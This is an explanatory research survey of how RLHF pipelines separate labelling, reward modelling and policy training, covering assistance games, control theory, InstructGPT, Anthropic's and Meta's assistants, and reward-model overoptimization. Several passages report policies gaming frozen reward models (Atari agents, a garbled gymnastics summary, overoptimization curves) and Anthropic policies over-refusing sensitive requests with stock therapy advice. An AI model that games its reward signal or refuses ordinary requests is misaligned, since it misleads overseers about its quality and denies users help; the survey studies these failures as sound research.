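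Freezing the reward model also makes faults easier to find. Suppose Maria's email program starts writing much longer replies halfway through training. With live labelling, the labellers may have begun to favour long replies, the latest reward model may have learned the wrong thing, or the PPO settings may be bad. All of these change during the run, and researchers cannot replay it exactly because the labels depended on what the policy wrote. With a frozen reward model, the labels and scoring rule are fixed, so researchers can compare scores from the start and end of a run. They can also use the model to score short and long replies directly. If it scores long replies too highly, they check the labels. If not, they rerun PPO with different settings against the same reward model.

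Researchers at Facebook had already reached a similar view with a simpler system. In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) trained a program to answer questions and improve from a teacher's feedback. They pointed out that live feedback requires synchronising many copies of the program while each talks to a different person, whereas one fixed version can answer a large batch of questions. In simulation, batch size hardly affected performance. When one method was trained to convergence on each batch before the next was collected, its accuracy rose from 74 to 98 per cent over six rounds.

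Another of their methods, which learned to predict the teacher's words, became unstable, with accuracy of 100, 30, 100 and 29 per cent over the last four rounds. Each batch came from the program's own answers, so once it answered nearly everything correctly, the next batch contained too few corrections to learn from, and the program began to give the same response every time. Mixing in random answers or balancing the kinds of feedback largely fixed this.

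These are the clearest reasons developers have given for separating the steps, and they concern when to collect labels. Neither Ziegler and colleagues nor the OpenAI team that adopted batches in 2020 weighed assistance games as an alternative. Their complaints about live labelling would apply to an assistance game that trained with real people, but less to one that trained with a simulated person, who answers immediately.

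### Retraining on everything so far

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) followed the recommendation when training models to summarize Reddit posts. They used larger models in the style of GPT-3, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and first trained them to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to labellers and retraining the models on all the data so far. They called this the "offline" setting, but it was batched in the sense used here because later batches included summaries by newer policies.

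The slower pace left time to train the labellers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the team hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so they earned no more by rushing. The researchers first did many comparisons themselves and wrote instructions based on their disagreements. New labellers did a paid trial and received explanations of the researchers' choices. Only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on, and the team later let its weakest performers go. Labellers could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and discuss difficult cases on video calls.

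For each pair of summaries, labellers first wrote down what they understood from each one without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities. They then read the post and recorded a preference on a nine-point scale. Between 10 and 20 per cent of each person's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could compare labellers with each other. Most batches also repeated the same comparison, between an early model's summaries and the human-written ones, so the team could check whether the labellers' standards were shifting. The standards stayed roughly constant.

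On one set of summaries, labellers agreed with researchers 77 ± 2 per cent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4 per cent. Labellers and researchers also agreed about 73 per cent of the time over the whole training set. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because guessing between two options gives 50 per cent agreement, but the gap between labellers and researchers had closed. The remaining disagreement came largely from the difficulty of the comparisons. Even researchers agreed only about 65 per cent of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy.

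The team trained four successive versions of the reward model and released its dataset, which had grown to 64,832 comparisons. The paper lists where each version's labels came from, and the totals show how much the team relied on summaries from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

| Reward model | Comparisons | Comparisons that include such a policy |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 10,790 | 0 |
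| Second version | 41,914 | 0 |
| Third version | 47,145 | 2,599 |
| Fourth version | 64,709 | 14,680 |

Most labels were therefore comparisons among human summaries, outputs of models trained only to imitate them, and some summaries that a reward model had picked as the best of several. Policies trained with PPO appear in under a quarter of the final dataset but in more than two thirds of the comparisons added for the last version. The team chose what to label as the project went along, and thought a simpler, more systematic plan would probably work as well.

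The results were much better than in 2019. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times that size trained only to imitate. The figure for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy was about 70 per cent, or 65 per cent after the team corrected for its longer summaries. In a separate rating task, labellers gave the larger policy's summaries a perfect score 45 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for the human-written summaries and 20 per cent for an imitation model of the same size. The larger policy also summarised news almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although its training included no labels for news articles.

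These comparisons leave out an important baseline, a model trained to imitate excellent summaries that people wrote in the same amount of labelling time. The team did not have the resources to collect those summaries. The labels it did collect took thousands of hours, and reinforcement learning for the larger policy took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor. It is also unclear how much of the improvement over 2019 came from batching, because Stiennon and colleagues also used bigger models, better-trained labellers and a changed training algorithm, and they did not run a live version for comparison.

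### Why the Pong failure did not return

In 2017, agents trained on labels gathered only at the start did badly. Batched collection is consistent with that finding because labellers judge each new policy. But between rounds, a policy trains for a long time against a reward model that nobody corrects, which is how the Atari agents had learned to exploit their frozen reward models.

Pretraining makes this less dangerous. The early Pong clips showed hardly any winning, but GPT-2's first summaries included accurate ones, so the reward model could learn to prefer them from the first batch of labels. Pretraining also helps the reward model itself. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that the style tasks needed few new labels because a pretrained language model can learn to recognise sentiment from a handful of examples, as earlier work had shown.

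The KL penalty helps keep the policy's output similar to text that people have judged. To test its effect, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with progressively weaker penalties against the third version of their reward model, which they kept frozen. At first the labellers liked the summaries more. Then their opinion fell while the reward model's predictions stayed high, and eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that people liked least. In an example that OpenAI published, a heavily optimised policy summarised a post by a 28-year-old asking whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. The garbled summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

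A policy can still exploit a frozen reward model, and the penalty only limits how far the policy can move before the next batch of labels. Whether new batches are needed depends on the task. Labels gathered once were enough to teach a cheerful tone, but they seem to have been less adequate for summaries, where the policy had to change more.

### Live labelling without the labellers

Developers are still looking for the right interval between rounds of labelling, though some have since settled on roughly weekly rounds. Lambert still lists the two main challenges of preference data as the cost and complexity of collecting it and the need to collect it on the outputs of the model in training. Meanwhile, theorists have strengthened the case for more frequent updates. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a fixed dataset limits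 what offline training can learn, and that efficient learning requires actively collecting new data.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared batched and online schedules at Google DeepMind on a language model with nine billion parameters. Their batched version collected 25,600 comparisons per round and then retrained both the reward model and the policy from their starting points. They noted that shorter rounds give better results but require more computation, because every round adds another full retraining. Their online version avoids this by making a small update to both models after every 64 comparisons.

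With earlier online methods, performance collapsed after a certain amount of training. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal. They also had the system estimate how uncertain its reward model was and request comparisons of the pairs of responses that would be most informative. With this second change, fewer than 20,000 comparisons gave the same performance as 200,000 offline ones.

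The tenfold saving is relative to offline collection, not to batches, and part of it comes from choosing better questions. Asghari and colleagues also tried online training without a reward model, updating the policy directly from the choices, but it did worse than the version with one. A reward model was therefore useful even when the steps were not separated in time.

But the experiment replaced human labellers with a larger reward model, trained on real human judgements, that answered immediately. This avoided the half-hour delays and careless workers that had troubled Ziegler and colleagues. The experiment shows that continuous updates can make much better use of each label, but developers who want to use real people still have to solve the quality problems that led OpenAI to switch to batches.

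## 2020 to 2023: What separating the steps gives up in theory

OpenAI separated its training steps because live labelling was hard to run. Theorists asked whether an assistant that learns first and acts afterwards would do worse than one that does both at once, even if every step worked perfectly. The answer depends on what the assistant can still learn after it starts to act.

### Acting once the learning is over

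The simplest case is the two-phase game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed in 2016, in which the robot first learns from the human and then acts alone. Nothing it does alone brings new information about $\theta$, so its belief $b$ stays the same until the end, and a policy $\pi$ earns on average

$$\sum_\theta b(\theta)\, V^\pi_\theta,$$

where $V^\pi_\theta$ is the total that $\pi$ would earn if $\theta$ were the truth. The weights never change, so this sum equals what $\pi$ would earn under a single reward function, the average of all the possible ones. The robot can therefore do no better than to maximise that average as if it were the true reward. If the reward is linear in $\theta$, the robot only needs the mean of $\theta$.

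This is a strong argument for the decoupled pipeline. A reward model gives each reply a single score, with no measure of uncertainty. The theorem implies that leaving out the uncertainty does no harm if the score is the right average and no more information will arrive. But Maria's program receives her edits every day after its training ends, so it does not meet the second condition.

### Paperclips and staples

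The paper's example shows how the human can help a robot that learns first and acts later. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples at $\theta p + (1-\theta) q$, where $\theta$ is her taste, and at the start every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The paper's main text gives no expected totals, so the totals below are calculated from its rules.

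Suppose she acts as if she were alone. She makes two paperclips if $\theta$ is above ½ and two staples if it is below, which earns her 1.5 on average. When the robot sees two paperclips, it believes $\theta$ is uniformly distributed between ½ and 1, with a mean of ¾. At that mean, 90 paperclips are worth 67.5, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 staples are worth 22.5, so the robot makes 90 paperclips. By symmetry, it earns the same amount when it sees two staples, so the expected total is $1.5 + 67.5 = 69$.

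The robot chooses poorly when she is nearly indifferent. At $\theta = 0.49$ she makes two staples, and the robot follows with 90 staples worth 45.9 to her, although 50 of each would have been worth 50. She can prevent this by making one of each, which lowers the value of her own output from 1.02 to 1 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

To find out when the signal pays, compare the two totals for a $\theta$ above ½. Two paperclips lead to $2\theta + 90\theta = 92\theta$, and one of each leads to $1 + 50 = 51$. They are equal at $\theta = 51/92$, or about 0.554. By symmetry the lower limit is $41/92$, or about 0.446, and this is the band that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give for the optimal pair. The expected total becomes

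$$\frac{10}{92}\cdot 51 \;+\; 2\int_{51/92}^{1} 92\,\theta\, d\theta \;\approx\; 5.54 + 63.73 = 69.27.$$

Averaged over all values of $\theta$, her signal lowers the reward from her own action by 0.006 and raises the reward from the robot's action by 0.278. A robot that knew $\theta$ exactly would bring the total reward to 69.28, so her three possible signals give it nearly all the information it can use.

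The robot's behaviour is the same in both versions. Even if it expects the human to act as if alone, it takes her making one of each to mean that $\theta$ is exactly ½, and makes 50 of each. As in the kitchen games, the gain comes from the human's teaching, but she has to know what the robot can make. If she signalled indifference for every $\theta$ between ⅓ and ⅔, the total would fall to about 68.1, which is worse than not signalling at all. Labellers in a decoupled pipeline usually know much less than she does about what the policy will do with their answers.

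The difference between 69 and 69.27 is 0.4 per cent. The example proves that a loss can exist but was not meant to measure its size. In a second experiment, a simulated human steered a robot around a map, and the robot then had to collect reward on its own from a random starting point. When the human acted for her own benefit, she went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. When she was teaching the robot, she also visited the other good area. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot lost significantly less reward when the human had taught it.

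The robot did best when it modelled the human as fairly reliable. If it modelled her behaviour as random, it learned nothing from her path, and if it modelled her as perfect, too many different rewards predicted the same path.

### Behaviour that needs a single policy

In both experiments, the robot stopped learning when it started work. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Shah, Pedro Freire, Neel Alex and colleagues, examines what an assistant loses by stopping then, and Shah explained the argument on TalkRL. In their definition of reward learning, one module interacts with the human and forms a guess about her reward, which may be a probability distribution. A second module uses that guess to choose actions that maximise the expected reward. They proved that this is equivalent to an assistance game restricted so that in the first phase the human and the assistant only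 communicate, and in the second the assistant only acts.

An assistant in the full game could follow the same schedule, so it never does worse if both assistants are optimal and have the same correct human model. Shah described three kinds of behaviour that the restrictions rule out.

One thing lost by separating the steps is the ability to follow a plan that depends on an answer the assistant does not have yet. Suppose a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who can't be reached until she gets home from the office at six. It does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The robot can make the crust before she arrives, then ask about the filling and finish the pie. If the crust takes an hour and the rest takes half an hour, she can eat at 6:30. A robot that has to finish learning before it acts can start early and guess the filling, with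 a two-in-three chance of being wrong if all three are equally likely, or it can ask her at six and serve the pie at 7:30.

Separating the steps also gives up the ability to ask only questions that matter. Shah imagined a household robot whose learning module works alone. It asks when its owner likes to eat dinner, what colour she would paint the house, and where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. Each answer gives it some information about her preferences. But to know that the last question can wait, the robot has to predict which situations it will face, and the planning module makes that prediction.

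The third is learning from what someone does while helping her do it. If she starts to collect ingredients for a pie, the assistant can infer that she is making one and fetch the mixing bowl. A reward learner could watch her bake a whole pie once and help the next time.

Shah's team analysed a common suggestion, which was to alternate the modules, with ten steps of learning, then ten of acting, and so on. They concluded that this does not solve the problem. The acting module still doesn't plan around the answers that the next round of learning will bring, and the learning module still has no information about which answers the plan needs. OpenAI's batches alternate in a similar way, but between training runs, and they solve a different problem, which is that a reward model goes out of date as the policy changes.

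In Maria's example, the loss shrinks as the assistant learns. Compared with an assistant that can ask about the tone, one that can only guess loses 0.7 on the first draft, 0.1 after one deleted greeting, and nothing after that.

These arguments concern what an assistant should do and leave open how to build one. Shah said that the paper assumes its agents are optimal, to check whether people would want optimal behaviour. He called computing such agents intractable.

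### Learning from comparisons alone

Theoretical results also support the decoupled pipeline. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that learning from comparisons need not be harder than learning from rewards, even though a comparison shows which of two results is better but not by how much. Under certain conditions, developers can keep an existing reinforcement learning algorithm and put a small program between it and the people who compare results.

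The program stores one episode of random behaviour as a reference, along with every reward function that fits the answers so far.

1. The learning algorithm produces an episode and requests its reward.
2. If the remaining reward functions nearly agree on how much better this episode is than the reference, the program returns that difference, and nobody has to judge anything.
3. If they disagree, people compare the episode with the reference many times. The program converts the share who prefer it into a difference in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 73 per cent means a difference of about 1, as in the Pong example.
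4. The program returns this difference and discards the reward functions that do not fit it.

The algorithm needs exactly as many episodes as it would with the true reward. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons is at most

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\epsilon)^2}.$$

Here $d$ measures how varied the possible reward functions are, and $g(\epsilon)$ is the error in the reward that the algorithm can tolerate while still getting within $\epsilon$ of the best policy. The length of training does not appear. This supports the reason that Christiano and colleagues gave for learning a separate reward, which was to save human time. The guarantee has four conditions:

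- People's choices depend on the difference in reward through a function that the developers know, such as the Bradley-Terry formula.
- The slope of that function is at least $\alpha$ everywhere, so that a larger difference always shows up in the answers.
- The true reward is among the functions the program starts with.
- The learning algorithm tolerates small errors in the reward, as most do.

Wang, Liu and Jin showed that without either of the first two conditions it can be impossible to identify the best policy, however many answers people give. The second condition excludes a judge who never makes a mistake. Suppose she always prefers A to B and B to C, and a policy has to choose between getting B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. If B is nearly as good as A, it should take B, and if B is hardly better than C, it should toss the coin. Her answers are the same in both cases,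 so they can't show which choice is better. A judge who sometimes errs gives more information, because she errs more often when the options are close.

The bound also grows as the slope shrinks, because it contains $1/\alpha^2$. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the slope is about 0.2 at a reward difference of 1 and about 0.00005 at a difference of 10, where nearly everyone gives the same answer. Allowing differences of up to 10 instead of 1 therefore makes the bound roughly 19 million times larger. This is a worst case, but it suggests that the theorem guarantees little about long tasks whose results can differ greatly.

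The result supports a separate reward module, but not learning the whole reward before training the policy. Wang, Liu and Jin criticise that approach and name InstructGPT as an example. They argue that without good data from the start, collecting the right episodes to label is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. In their method, the learning algorithm does the exploring, and people give labels only when the remaining candidate reward functions disagree. The 2017 Pong agents, trained on labels of random play, had run into this problem. Language model developers start from a model that already writes well, which probably explains why they have managed with fewer rounds of labelling.

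Even here, keeping the modules separate can require more comparisons. When people compare whole episodes, the number of comparisons in one of the paper's examples grows with the cube of $d$. When the researchers instead had the learning algorithm choose its policy and its reward estimate together, the growth became linear. They attributed the faster growth to treating the algorithm as a black box. However, the number of comparisons in the combined version also depends on how hard it is to learn how the environment works.

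Human choices may also fit no reward function. Someone might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and experiments since the 1960s have found such cycles. For these cases, the paper proposes finding a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. With a perfect cycle of three options, this policy would pick each option a third of the time. The method trains two copies of the learner against each other and uses people's comparisons to decide which one wins, so there is no reward model to train separately.

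These theorems are compatible with Shah's argument. Wang, Liu and Jin analyze what it takes to train a good policy for one fixed reward, such as one shared by a group of labellers. Shah's examples concern an already trained assistant helping a person whose wishes it doesn't know yet. The program above could teach an assistant what labellers think of formal emails with modest resources, but Maria's assistant would still have to find out what she thinks of them.

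### The same question in control theory

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone trained a reward model. A ship's autopilot with a noisy position sensor has to both estimate the ship's position and steer. According to *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011), one of the most fundamental principles of feedback theory is that engineers can solve these two problems separately in certain cases.

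How far estimation and control can be separated depends on what the estimator passes to the controller. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) describes the most general version, in which the estimator passes on a full probability distribution over the hidden state and the controller uses it to choose an action. This split loses nothing. Assistance games can be split the same way, since some optimal assistant acts only on the visible state and its belief about the hidden state. But the controller must still be planned with the estimator in mind, because an action now can change the belief the controller receives later.

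A more drastic method is certainty equivalence, where the controller receives only the best estimate and acts as if it were correct. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, call it the simplest and most widely used policy for such problems. It is optimal when the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and the cost is quadratic. The quadratic cost is easy to check. If the right length for a reply is $\theta$, with mean $m$ and variance $P$, and the assistant writes $u$ words, then

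$$\mathbb{E}\left[(u-\theta)^2\right] = (u-m)^2 + P.$$

The uncertainty adds a constant, so the best choice is $u = m$ whether or not the assistant is sure. The uncertainty doesn't affect planning for later steps either, because in this linear system steering moves the ship by a known amount and doesn't change how clear the next position reading is.

Control theorists say that an action has a dual effect when it also affects how much the controller learns. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, measured how much worse certainty equivalence performs in that case. Their controller had two moves to keep a quantity near zero while a constant drift pushed it upwards. It did not know how strongly its input affected the quantity, or in which direction, and its best estimate of the effect was zero. A certainty-equivalent controller treats that estimate as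 correct, so it applies no input, learns nothing about the effect and has an average cost of 24.10. The optimal controller makes a moderate push at the start to see which way the quantity moves, then uses what it has learned, and its average cost is 17.60.

In the other six cases Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated, certainty equivalence still did worse than the optimum, but mostly because it pushed too hard given the uncertainty. A controller that allowed for the uncertainty but never planned to learn came within 1 per cent of the optimum in five of the six. They attributed this partly to the short task and partly to accidental learning, since any push gave some information about its effect. Planning to learn was valuable in the one case where the obvious action gave no information.

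A rough test for an assistant is whether the user keeps giving it information whatever it does. Someone steering a robot arm with a joystick does, which is why Javdani and colleagues could leave out actions taken only to learn. Alice's robot learns nothing about the filling unless it asks. An assistant that answers a single vague request is closer to Alice's robot, especially if the user takes the first answer and leaves.

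Bar-Shalom and Tse argued in 1974 that, for the class of problems they considered, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if actions have no dual effect. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found a counterexample to the "only if" part and a weaker condition that is still sufficient.

Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson went further with a very small model in which a controller chooses an input $u$ and observes $\theta u$ plus noise. The observation reduces the variance of its belief about $\theta$ from $P$ to $P/(1+Pu^2)$. If the variance starts at 1, an input of 0 leaves it unchanged and an input of 3 cuts it to 0.1. Certainty equivalence can still be the best choice at a given step if the expected future cost is the same whichever input the controller picks. So an assistant may lose nothing by ignoring what it could learn, either because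 its actions do not affect what it learns or because the knowledge would not improve anything later.

The decoupled pipeline resembles certainty equivalence, with the reward model as the estimate. It separates estimation from control more completely, though, because an autopilot updates its estimate at every step, while a finished language model has no reward model to update. Any later learning about the user has to happen inside the policy, as it reads the conversation.

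### Why Shah left the algorithms alone

Shah still agreed with the 2020 paper when he spoke to TalkRL in about 2022. He thought AI systems should reason as the assistance framework suggests, and said he would argue for this inside DeepMind. But he had no plans to work on the mathematics again. He had already made his point, and he thought finding algorithms that optimise the assistance objective directly was a less valuable use of his time.

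He has argued more specifically in online posts that algorithms for assistance games rely on explicit probabilities over rewards, which may have a vast number of dimensions, and that researchers have no good techniques for maintaining those probabilities. He expected very capable AI to arrive before such techniques did. This is a form of the tractability argument, and Chan later also judged that the games were too hard to apply to large models.

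His other reason would remain even with unlimited computing power. In deep learning, the training algorithm searches for a network that scores well, and that network does the reasoning. The kind of assistant Shah wants would need a network that stays uncertain about what people want and reduces that uncertainty by watching them. Developers don't design that reasoning and can only reward behaviour on training inputs, and many networks behave the same way on those inputs but reason differently. Shah wrote that he would be much keener on assistance games if the most capable systems worked by explicit planning or search.

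He saw the framework as a precise description of a good assistant, but thought it still needed a method for building one. In the LessWrong discussion *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, a participant summarised one critic's view that specifying a learning rule that ends at the right goal is as hard as specifying the goal itself. Shah partly agreed. He wrote that nobody knows how to specify the human model and the set of possible rewards correctly, and that an assistant with a slightly wrong human model might end up with a harmful goal. He was not sure how likely that was, since people give plenty of evidence about the outcomes they most want to avoid.

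These views come from a researcher who favours assistance games and works at a lab that trains large models. The researcher expressed them after the labs had adopted RLHF, so they cannot explain the original choice, but they help explain why the researcher did not try to reverse it.

Researchers have since made progress on the computation. In 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues presented learning algorithms that guarantee a fixed fraction of the best joint policy's reward, although the human and the assistant each learn separately. The guarantee depends on the human changing her behaviour rarely while the assistant adapts quickly, so that her actions keep a stable meaning.

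Evidence about how a network reasons is limited to small problems, such as the slot-machine games on which Chan's team could check its trained network against a conventional solver. Writing email is far too large a problem for such a solver, so the developers of an email assistant cannot make the same check.

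## 2022 to 2026: Reusing a reward model, and the limits of reuse

A finished language model runs without its reward model, but developers can reuse the reward model to train more policies, pick good answers, or check whether a new version is better than the last. How long it stays useful depends on how much the text it scores has changed from the text people last labelled.

### One reward model for three policies

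OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them. Ouyang and colleagues explained that reward models with 175 billion parameters were less stable in training and would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO. PPO uses a second network to predict upcoming reward, and the team initialized that network as a copy of the reward model. In early tests, reward models with 6 billion parameters led to equally strong policies. Using one reward model also made it easier to see the effect of policy size.

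For each of 33,207 prompts, a labeller ranked between four and nine outputs. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the rankings contained at least about 200,000 comparisons, minus ties. Pairs from one ranking repeat much of the same information, and when the team shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Training on all the pairs from one prompt at once prevented this.

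Training a policy took little computation compared with pretraining the language model it started from. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each about $10^{20}$ calculations. Training the largest InstructGPT model to imitate answers written by people took 4.9, and the PPO stage took 60. The PPO figure includes processing some ordinary pretraining text, which the team mixed in to limit the loss of skills such as translation. Together, the two stages took 1.8 per cent as much computation as pretraining. Labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times its size.

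The team also tested whether the reward model could predict the choices of people who had not supplied its labels. It split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent for the fifth group, against 72.4 per cent for labellers in the training set. So the model learned more than the habits of particular workers, though all the labellers came through the same hiring process.

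A reward model is harder to reuse for a new purpose. The team told workers to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because it cared more about those. A reward model reflects the priorities its labellers were given, so developers who change their priorities need new labels.

### Weekly rounds

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with the model, which offered two responses at each turn. In helpfulness conversations they picked the better response, while in harmlessness conversations they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response.

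| Where the responses came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A language model trained to act as if it had just read sample conversations | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several responses, usually 16, as scored by a first reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies trained with reinforcement learning, replaced about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

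OpenAI had moved to batches mainly because live labelling was hard to run. Anthropic's team kept collecting labels because its reward models were less reliable at high scores, which the researchers thought was due to a shortage of very good responses in the data. They collected labels in rounds, as OpenAI had, each time on responses from the best policy so far, and kept all the old comparisons. They called this "online" training, although they trained new models in each round.

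As the responses improved, people's choices became harder to predict. The final reward model was right 74 per cent of the time on comparisons from the first source, 70 per cent on those from the second and 67 per cent on those from the third.

A controlled test gives stronger evidence for the new rounds than anything from 2019 or 2020. Bai and colleagues trained one policy on 44,000 comparisons from the first source and another on about 15,000 from each of the three sources, with the same settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, and the number of labels cannot explain this because the totals were about equal. The team warned that its crowdworkers had probably improved during the project, which may also have made the later labels more useful.

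Workers had collected the harmlessness data for a different purpose. They always picked the more harmful response, so conversations got worse as they went on, and the data included few thoughtful answers to harmful requests. A refusal alone could earn a very high score from the reward model. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. The team partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask workers to pick the best response in future.

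Meta followed the same schedule on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of openly released models, describes 1.4 million comparisons collected in weekly batches, nearly nine times Anthropic's total. Workers wrote a prompt, saw responses from two versions of the model and recorded how strongly they preferred one. The team trained five versions in all, collecting comparisons on the latest one before training the next. A PPO run on the largest model took 200 to 400 steps of about 330 seconds, or between 18 and 37 hours, so it fit easily between two weekly batches.

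Meta also fitted two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two aims sometimes conflict. The safety model was slightly more accurate on safety comparisons, at 64.5 per cent against 62.8, and the helpfulness model was more accurate on helpfulness comparisons, at 63.2 per cent against 56.2. During PPO, the policy received the safety score if the team had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score fell below 0.15, and otherwise it received the helpfulness score. Developers can change such a rule without refitting either model.

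### Four uses for one score

These projects used their reward models for four jobs.

- **Training policies.** InstructGPT's single reward model trained policies of three sizes.
- **Picking the best of several answers.** Anthropic generated up to 16 responses to a message and showed crowdworkers the highest-scoring one, with no change to the model's weights. This made conversations slower, and Anthropic raised the workers' pay after they pointed it out.
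- **Filtering data.** Meta's largest model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the team trained it to imitate the highest-scoring one. Smaller models trained on answers selected from the largest one. The third version learned only from the second version's best answers and got worse at rhyming poems, so the team began to include the best answers from all earlier versions.
- **Tracking progress.** Meta compared candidate models by their reward scores and saved human evaluation for the main versions. OpenAI used scores to decide how long to train its imitation models. The usual measure of error suggested stopping after one pass over the data, but reward scores and human ratings both kept improving with more.

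OpenAI's researchers also used the reward model to score the entries in a contest, in which each of them spent an hour looking for the introductory text that best made plain GPT-3 follow instructions.

No part of an assistance game is as easy to reuse for all of this, because the game's human model does not grade finished answers and its reward differs from user to user. Ouyang and Meta's developers describe reuse as a saving, but the idea that it helped the separate design spread is a later inference.

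A policy trained to score well on a reward model will do so, which makes that model a biased judge of the policy. The latest Llama 2 beat ChatGPT by a wider margin when Meta's own reward models were the judge than when GPT-4 was, although it still won more than 60 per cent of the time with GPT-4. In a human evaluation on about 4,000 other prompts, the largest Llama 2 model was about level with ChatGPT, winning 36 per cent of comparisons and tying 31.5 per cent. The different prompts explain some of the gap. Meta's team had anticipated the problem and also scored its models with a second reward model trained on more varied public data. It saw no divergence, and suspected that regularly collecting new labels had helped to prevent one.

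### Measuring how far a policy can go

If a policy trains too far against a fixed reward model, its true quality falls, which is called overoptimization. Using people to find where this starts would be very expensive, because they would have to judge the policy at many points in training, for many reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used InstructGPT's reward model as the judge, treating its scores as the truth and calling it the "gold" model.

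1. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always choosing the one it scored higher.
2. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimised against each proxy, either with PPO or by generating $n$ answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest, which is called best-of-$n$.
4. The gold model scored the results, showing how good they really were.

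They measured how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between it and the starting policy. If the starting policy's gold score is 0, the gold score after moving a distance $d$ was close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes how fast the score improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how fast the improvement disappears. Each method has its own values for these constants. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using $n$ up to 1,000, then tested its predictions with $n$ up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

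The best point to stop reinforcement learning is at a distance of $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score peaks at $\beta d^*$. The score falls back to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance. With the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the score is 1.45 at a distance of 2, peaks at 1.79 at a distance of about 4.5, falls to 1.35 at 8 and reaches 0 at about 12. Beyond a distance of about 12, people would have been better off with the untrained model. The proxy's score rises throughout, so it can't be used to locate the peak.

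Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This fits OpenAI's experience of sharing one reward model among policies of different sizes, though the test covered only two sizes. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so policies could train against them for longer. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training a reward model on four times as many comparisons improved the outcome a lot, but showing it the same comparisons four times did not.

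In these experiments, the KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

Anthropic used a cheaper way to detect the danger that required no new labels. It split its comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. It then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. This method catches only errors that the two models do not share.

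### When to collect new labels

The formula also gives an estimate of what regular relabelling is worth. Suppose developers collect fresh labels $k$ times and the policy covers a distance of $d/k$ in each round. If every round behaves like the first, the total is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) + \beta d \ln k.$$

The last term is the gain. With the made-up values above and a distance of 4.5, it is 1.79 for one round, 3.04 for two and 4.28 for four. Doubling the number of rounds adds the same amount each time, so the second batch of labels adds much more than the tenth. Developers should relabel before the policy reaches its peak, and a new round adds more the further they want to move the policy.

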